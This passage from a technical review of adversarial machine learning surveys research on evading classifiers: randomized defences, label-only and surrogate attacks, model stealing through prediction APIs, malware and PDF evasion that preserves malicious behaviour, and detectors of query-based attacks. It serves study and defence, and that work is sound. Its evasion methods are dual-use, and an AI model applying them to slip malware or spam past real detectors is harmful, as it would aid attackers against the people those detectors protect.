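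At least one of the suggested families looks easy to evade under an ℓ1 cost at moderate accuracy. In logistic regression, the instances the classifier flags with probability at least t form a half-space for any t. The attacker can therefore still check the corners of the cost ball, using a batch of queries to estimate the probability at each corner, and repeat the search for a range of values of t. For fixed ε and λ, the number of queries should grow only polynomially with D. A pair of Gaussians with the same covariance gives the same kind of model. Madani and Vlajic (2019) studied the problem for the wider convex-inducing family in *Near-optimal Evasion of Randomized Convex-inducing Classifiers in Adversarial Environments*.

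### A secret chosen once

Majority voting removes noise only if the noise is redrawn for each query. A defender could instead make one random choice in secret, such as which classifier to install, and keep it. Repeating a query would then always return the same label, so the attacker would learn nothing from the repeats but would also have no noise to remove.

The original problem already covers this case, because the attacker knows the family of classifiers but not which member is in use. How much this secrecy helps depends on the family. Keeping a linear classifier's weights secret gives little protection, since Lowd and Meek's attacker recovers them in about L·D queries. If the secret is the position of the hidden pocket from the previous section, the attacker can need 2¹⁰⁰ queries, even without noise in the answers.

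A defender can also compute the noise from a secret key and the instance. Repeating a query then always returns the same answer, but the attacker can query many slightly different instances and take the majority answer. If the features are continuous and the noise is unrelated from one instance to the next, this works about as well as repeating a query does when the noise is fresh each time.

### Switching between classifiers

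Vorobeychik and Li studied a defender who trains two classifiers and picks one at random for each instance, the first with probability p. The attacker collects labelled instances and trains a single copy, as in their deterministic theorem. If the two classifiers disagree on a share Δ of instances, the best possible copy has an error of

Δ · min{p, 1 − p}.

The best copy is the classifier that the defender uses more often. It is wrong when the defender uses the other classifier and the two disagree. If they disagree on 20 per cent of instances and the defender chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, the copy's error rate is 10 per cent.

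Vorobeychik and Li say that this answers another of Nelson and colleagues' open questions, but it concerns copying from samples and gives no query count for finding a low-cost instance. The remaining error also matters less to an evading attacker than it may seem. The attacker can't predict which of the two classifiers will be used, but can learn where they disagree through repeated queries and look for an instance that both let through. Vorobeychik and Li acknowledge that such an instance succeeds every time, whatever p is, but set this case aside because one may be hard to find.

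Their main model assumes instead that the attacker evades one of the two classifiers and gets past the other only when the two agree. The defender should then choose between them with equal probability, even if one is much more accurate, and the attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, where Δ is the share of instances on which the classifiers disagree. The benefit is small when both classifiers are accurate. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 5 per cent of instances can disagree on at most 10 per cent, so the attack still succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time. In tests on the Enron emails, with two classifiers that used separate halves of the features, randomisation made copying less accurate, but the advantage shrank as the defender trained on more data and the classifiers became more alike.

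Against indiscriminate attacks, which tamper with a broad range of instances, the defender usually does best by always using the more accurate classifier. Vorobeychik and Li were surprised that the best policy tended to be one of these extremes. They had expected the probabilities to shift gradually towards the better classifier.

### Noise against label-only attacks

HopSkipJump, the label-only attack on image classifiers described earlier, works much less well when even a few of the classifier's answers are random. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause tested it in *PopSkipJump* (2021) on MNIST digits, with a classifier that replaced a fixed share of its labels at random. With 5 per cent of labels replaced, the attack's final image was about 3.5 times as far from the original as it was without noise, and with 10 per cent it was about six times as far. Repeating each query three times and taking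 the majority label helped, but with 10 per cent replaced the distance was still more than double the noise-free distance.

Their own attack, PopSkipJump, chooses its queries more selectively. It assumes that the probability of each label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the evading instance and the target. After every answer, the attacker updates an estimate of the curve's centre, steepness and noise level, then queries the point that should be most informative. The next step is to find the direction that leads away from the boundary, and the same estimate determines how many samples this requires. This step averages many labels, so it can tolerate some wrong ones.

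PopSkipJump also takes these samples from a much wider area, with a radius about 1,700 times HopSkipJump's for CIFAR-10 images. Labels are less noisy further from the boundary, so this avoids many of the extra queries that noise near the midpoint would require.

| Share of labels replaced | Median queries, HopSkipJump with three repeats | Median queries, PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38,532 | 14,270 |
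| 5% | 42,009 | 17,856 |
| 10% | 40,813 | 17,931 |

PopSkipJump reached almost the same distance at all three noise levels, though it used about a quarter more queries at 10 per cent noise than at zero. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then tried other sources of randomness on MNIST and CIFAR-10: drawing the label from the network's output probabilities, switching off random neurons, adding Gaussian noise to the image, and randomly cropping and resizing it. Several of these were published defences. The final distances were about the same as for the undefended networks, and the team concluded that such defences offer "almost no extra robustness" to decision-based attacks.

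That conclusion is about distance, but Question 8 is about the number of queries, and there the same experiments show more benefit to the defender. At high noise levels the attack could take a million queries, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that noise can raise the number by orders of magnitude. That may be enough to stop an attacker with a limited number of queries. They also measured the distance to the point where the true label and the wrong one are equally likely, so an attacker who needs to evade the classifier reliably would have to go further.

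### Randomised ensembles

Defenders have a different kind of theoretical argument, about whether a nearby evading instance exists at all. Pinot and colleagues used game theory in 2020 to argue that some randomised classifier can be more robust than any deterministic one, provided the attacker's strategy is deterministic. Meunier and colleagues removed that condition a year later. Randomising helps because the attacker must commit to an instance before the defender draws a classifier.

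For example, suppose each instance has two features and the target is at the origin. One classifier lets an instance through when its first feature is above 1, and the other does so when its second feature is above 1. An attacker who can move up to 1.2 from the target always gets past either classifier alone, but gets past a random choice between them only half the time. An attacker who can move up to 1.5 can reach a point just beyond both boundaries, about 1.41 away, so randomising no longer helps the defender.

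Pinot and colleagues also trained such ensembles of neural networks, and on CIFAR-10 these seemed about 15 per cent more robust than a single network trained to resist attacks. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the attack used in this test was too weak. It followed the average of the directions that would fool each network. In the example with two features and a distance of 1.2, following the average leads to the point (0.85, 0.85), which fools neither classifier and makes the ensemble look perfectly robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, works on one classifier at a time and keeps a change only if it raises the overall chance of error. Under this attack, the ensembles did worse than the single network.

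ARC has the opposite weakness. In *Lattice Climber Attack*, Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) found that ARC can miss an instance that fools both classifiers when the region of such instances is small. Their attack tries to increase the number of classifiers that a single instance fools, and in their experiments it was better than earlier attacks at fooling several at once. They also list other randomised defences that failed under stronger attacks, including random image transformations that came second among defences in a 2017 competition. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, excludes randomised ones because they often "only make gradient-based attacks harder but do not substantially improve robustness".

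The attackers in this work on ensembles know every classifier in full. Their success shows that evading instances lie close to the target, but it doesn't show how many labels an outsider would need to find one.

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an instance, classifies each copy and returns the majority label. If the majority is large enough, it is provable that no instance within a certain ℓ2 distance has a different majority label, which puts a lower bound on the MAC. Lecuyer and colleagues had already used smoothing as a defence when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight form of this guarantee in 2019. Smoothing does little to raise the number of queries an attacker needs, because the majority vote removes most of the noise before the attacker sees an answer.

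## What changes under more realistic conditions?

The attacker in the 2010 problem sees only labels and has no data to learn from, but can submit any point in feature space to a classifier that never changes. Real attackers often have more information but less choice over which points they can submit, and real classifiers change. Questions 6, 7, 9 and 10 are about these differences.

### An attacker with similar training data

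In Question 6, the attacker knows the training algorithm and has some samples, which may be part of the classifier's training data, new draws from the same distribution, or draws from a slightly different one. The attacker trains a surrogate on them and studies it without querying the real classifier. Nelson and colleagues ask what the attacker can learn about the real classifier from the surrogate and how best to use it to guide a search.

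"Classifier Evasion" suggests bounding the difference between the surrogate's MAC and the real one, so that the attacker can start from a narrower range. In the earlier example with 100 features, multi-line search started with bounds of 1 and 16 and took five rounds. If a surrogate narrowed the range to between 4 and 5, the search would need only two rounds, or at most 400 queries instead of 1,000. The lower bound is more valuable because it is harder to prove. The attacker must rule out every instance with a lower cost, whereas a single passing instance proves an upper bound.

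The surrogate's error rate alone cannot provide such a bound. In the earlier example of two words that always occur together, a filter with weights of 2 and 0 and a copy with weights of 1 and 1 agree on every real email. Lowering the score by 6 requires removing three occurrences of the first word under the real filter, but six words under the copy. The copy's MAC is therefore twice the real one, and with 100 such words it could be 100 times as high. A useful theorem would need an assumption that excludes these cases. Even an attacker who knew the exact MAC would not know where to look. Knowing that the hidden pocket has a cost of 1 still leaves 2¹⁰⁰ places to check.

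*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first published in 2013 with Nelson as a co-author, tested how well a surrogate works without any such guarantee. The study used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, half for training and half for testing. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing objects tends to corrupt a PDF, and the size of a change was the number of keywords added.

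An attacker with full knowledge of a linear support vector machine almost always got a file past it after adding 5 to 10 keywords. Attackers who had only a surrogate, trained on 100 files labelled by the real classifier, succeeded only slightly less often.

These attackers looked for the lowest score within a fixed number of changes, rather than the passing file with the fewest changes, because a small adjustment of the threshold would catch a file that only just passes. A surrogate is also unreliable in regions where it has no training data, so Biggio and colleagues added a term that steers the search towards known harmless files. The term helped considerably against neural networks, whose scores were often too flat to guide the search, but it made linear classifiers harder to evade. The study measures success rates and doesn't show how close the results are to the MAC.

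*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) found that many surrogate attacks on image classifiers rely on the target's own training data or on knowing its number of classes. This makes the attacks look stronger than they would be without this information.

An attacker can also use a surrogate to choose better queries. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for attacks that look for the direction in which the boundary is closest to the original image. Such an attack usually tries small random changes of direction and uses the labels to find which ones bring the boundary closer. Ma and colleagues also include a change calculated from the surrogate.

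Their formulas show why this can help. For an image with 3,072 features, 200 random trials give an estimate whose expected cosine similarity to the best change is only about 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. A surrogate's recommendation with a similarity of 0.3 is already better. But if it is treated as just one more trial among the 200, the similarity of the combined estimate rises only to about 0.21. Ma and colleagues' stronger method therefore weights each recommendation by its quality, which takes slightly more queries. Their approach needed fewer queries than 11 earlier attacks in tests on two standard image sets. The theory covers the accuracy of the estimated direction, so neither this work nor the PDF study provides the bound on the two MACs that Nelson and colleagues proposed.

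### Seeing the score

Many classifiers compute a score g(x) and flag the instance if the score is above zero. Question 7 is how much an attacker gains from seeing this score, or other feedback beyond the label. Nelson and colleagues point out that D + 1 queries are enough to recover a linear g.

With D = 2, the function g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b has three unknowns. Suppose the attacker queries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and gets scores of −5, −3 and −4. The first score is b, so b = −5, and the increases from it to the other two scores are w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. A target at (4, 3) has a score of 6. Lowering x₁ by 3 brings the score to zero, so the MAC under an ℓ1 cost is 3, which the attacker can calculate without another query. An attacker who saw only labels would have received '−' three times and learned very little. The number of queries also no longer depends on ε, because the equations are exact.

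*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to commercial prediction services, which returned precise probabilities along with labels. In logistic regression, the logarithm of the odds is a linear function of the features, so each answer gives one linear equation. Tramèr and colleagues recovered such models with 41 queries on average, while Lowd and Meek's method, which uses only labels, took about 2,050.

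They also ran the attack on Amazon's and BigML's services, against models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon, they copied a digit classifier with 650 queries and an income predictor with 1,485. BigML used decision trees, which have no such equations to solve. But the probabilities often differed between leaves of a tree, which helped identify the leaf an input had reached. Copying two trees took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

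Scores also remove an obstacle from Question 3, where labels gave only approximate points on the boundary. For a support vector machine with a quadratic kernel and 100 features, 5,151 well-chosen queries with exact scores determine the whole function. The attacker can then search offline for the passing instance closest to the one they want to send, so this family is searchable for an attacker who sees scores. Other families remain hard. For example, a classifier with a hidden pocket could return the same score everywhere outside it, and the attacker would learn no more than from labels.

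### Queries that must be real objects

A spammer has to send an email, which the filter turns into a point in feature space, and can't submit such a point directly. In Question 9, Nelson and colleagues ask how to design real objects that produce the desired features, and how to adapt the search if the objects produce those features only approximately.

Several emails can have the same word counts, and some points in feature space match no email. For example, if one feature is the total number of words and another is the number of times "offer" appears, no email can have a total of three and five occurrences of "offer". Deleting one "offer" also lowers the total, unless the attacker adds a different word, which may change a third feature. But multi-line search needs queries that change one feature by an exact amount, such as 2.83, and leave the others unchanged.

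Limiting the attacker to real objects can raise the MAC but never lower it, since the minimum is then taken over fewer instances. It may also leave no instance that evades the classifier. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that if a malware detector flags every variant that still works, no search can succeed, however many queries it uses. A detector could flag them all by relying on something that every working variant must contain.

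*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalized these limits. Anyone designing an attack on real objects has to specify which changes the attacker can make, what the object must still do afterwards, how it will look to a human, and which automatic clean-up steps it must survive. Meeting these requirements usually alters other features too. These "side-effect features", as the paper calls them, can make the classifier more or less likely to flag the object.

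Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real evading object can exist only if some point in feature space evades the classifier and satisfies the known limits on the features. Such a point is enough if the attacker can also produce every permitted combination of feature values by making valid changes to the object. Image attacks come close to meeting this second condition because an attacker can change each pixel separately, but software attacks generally don't. Many attacks work without meeting it. In tests with about 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues evaded a well-known malware detector and a hardened version of it, usually within minutes per app. Their attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, so the experiment doesn't measure how many queries evasion takes.

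Another approach searches among real files from the start, which avoids having to turn features back into a file. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) did this with 500 malicious PDFs and local copies of two PDF malware classifiers, one of them designed to resist evasion. The program made random changes to each file, used the classifier's score to choose which variants to develop further, and ran the variants in an isolated virtual machine to check that the malicious behaviour survived. For each classifier, it found evading variants of all 500 files.

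That check matters because a file that evades detection but no longer works is useless to the attacker. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises existing packet-modifying attacks for omitting this check.

The PDF experiments also complicate the answer to Question 7. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) presented a method that evaded both PDF classifiers every time without using their scores, and it outperformed earlier methods that did use scores. Tramèr and colleagues found that scores greatly reduce the number of queries needed to copy a model, but this may not hold for an attacker who only wants to get one file past the classifier.

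None of these experiments looks for a near-minimal cost with a guaranteed number of queries. Proving such a guarantee would require a limit on how far the nearest real object can be from the point the algorithm would query.

### A classifier that retrains

Xu and colleagues assumed that the classifier does not adapt to the variants it receives. Question 10 is about a classifier that does adapt, by retraining on an attacker's queries. Will it converge to the true boundary, and how fast, or can the attacker mislead and evade it at the same time?

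A defender who retrains the classifier on the attacker's queries will have difficulty labelling them. If the defender labels them all '+', the classifier may learn to block the attack, but some of the queries can be harmless. Suppose a filter flags messages with a score above 5, and the attacker submits an ordinary newsletter with a score of 2. If the defender labels it '+' and lowers the threshold to catch it, the filter will also block every legitimate message with a score between 2 and 5. Nelson and colleagues note that causing such false positives is itself an attack on the classifier. But if the defender reuses the labels that the classifier gave, retraining will not correct its mistakes.

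*A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) avoids this problem by having the defender simulate the attack. The defender trains a classifier, computes how an attacker would alter each malicious training instance to evade it, adds the altered instances to the training set with the malicious label '+', and trains again. It repeats this until the simulated attack produces no new instances. The defender knows that these instances are malicious, so the label is always correct.

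When the process ends, the training set contains the simulated attacker's best response to the final classifier. The training loss therefore includes the full loss that this attack can cause on the training instances, plus the loss on older attack instances. Adversarial risk is the loss on the training data when the attacker alters every malicious instance. Li and colleagues conclude that their method minimises an upper bound on the lowest achievable adversarial risk.

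The guarantee holds only if the process finishes, the defender keeps every added instance, and the simulation finds the attacker's unique best response. Finding that response can be NP-hard, so a second theorem allows for an approximate search with random restarts, but its bound has an extra error term and holds only with a chosen probability. In experiments, the process usually finished within 5 to 20 rounds. On Enron emails with 30 yes-or-no features, it did nearly as well as a much slower method that optimises the adversarial risk directly.

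This is a theorem about a changed problem, since the classifier never learns from a real attacker's queries. A much older result covers that case for linear classifiers, provided that someone supplies the correct labels. The perceptron is a simple algorithm that adjusts a linear classifier after each mistake. Novikoff proved in 1962 that it makes at most

(R/γ)²

mistakes if some linear boundary through the origin separates the two classes, every instance is at least γ from that boundary, and none is further than R from the origin. The order of the instances doesn't matter, so the bound holds even if an attacker chooses them.

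With R = 10 and γ = 0.5, the perceptron makes at most 400 mistakes. An attacker who submits instances within 0.01 of the true boundary raises the limit to a million. The theorem also doesn't determine when the mistakes will happen, and each one may be a successful evasion. The theorem partly answers Question 10 but leaves open the case in which nobody can label the queries reliably.

### Detecting the search

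Instead of retraining the classifier, a defender can try to detect the attacker's queries, because label-only attacks send many very similar ones. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed storing each account's recent queries and comparing every new query with the most similar earlier ones. If the average distance is too small, the service cancels the account. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that only 0.1 per cent of ordinary training images would set off an alarm. They measured security by the number of times the system detects an attack before it succeeds, which is also the number of accounts the attacker loses.

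Later systems such as Blacklight compare queries across all accounts, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker. Blacklight stopped every standard attack in its original tests. But *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers who adapt to such a system can get past it. The best of the adapted attacks succeeded almost 100 per cent of the time against four of these defences, including Blacklight. Earlier attacks had almost always failed against the strongest defence.

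The most recent evidence is more favourable to the defender. Detectors that rely on similarity alone raise false alarms, for example when a customer submits consecutive frames from a surveillance camera. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) therefore also examine how the classifier's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, which leaves a pattern that ordinary similar images should lack. Their system detected up to 100 per cent of attack sequences with a false-positive rate of at most 6 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for another leading system. It also withstood the attack by Feng and colleagues.

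However, that attack predates the new system, and one designed to evade the system might do better. A false-alarm rate of six per cent is also high for a public service. If one sequence in a thousand is an attack, there will be about 60 false alarms for each real attack. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no system of this kind can detect an attacker who prepares the evading instance offline on a surrogate model.

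### When flagged queries cost more

If a defender suspends accounts or investigates users after flagged submissions, a query that returns '+' costs the attacker more than one that returns '−'. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore replace the plain query count with

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where the Qs are the numbers of all queries and of flagged queries, c₀ is the basic cost of a query, and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one.

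Existing attacks do badly by this measure. In tests on ImageNet, a large image collection, at least half of each attack's queries were flagged. HopSkipJump made a median of 1,752 queries, of which 953 were flagged. If each query counts as 1 and each flag adds 1,000, the total is about 955,000, nearly all of it from flags.

Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks and reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Under an ℓ2 distance, however, their stealthiest attack reduced flagged queries by a factor of up to 1.8 but made at least 350 times as many unflagged ones. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if a flagged query is roughly a thousand times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one.

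Unequal costs also affect the 2010 theory. Each time multi-line search raises its lower bound on the MAC, the classifier has just flagged all 2D corners, or 200 in the example with 100 features. No other method can avoid flags if the attacker sees only labels and knows only that the positive class is convex. The argument for the D in the lower bound under Question 1 relies only on flagged points, so an attacker with 100 features must trigger at least 100 flags to be certain of having an ε-IMAC. Visible scores can remove this minimum for simpler families. In the linear example with two features, three scores were enough to compute the MAC, and the classifier flagged none of the queries.
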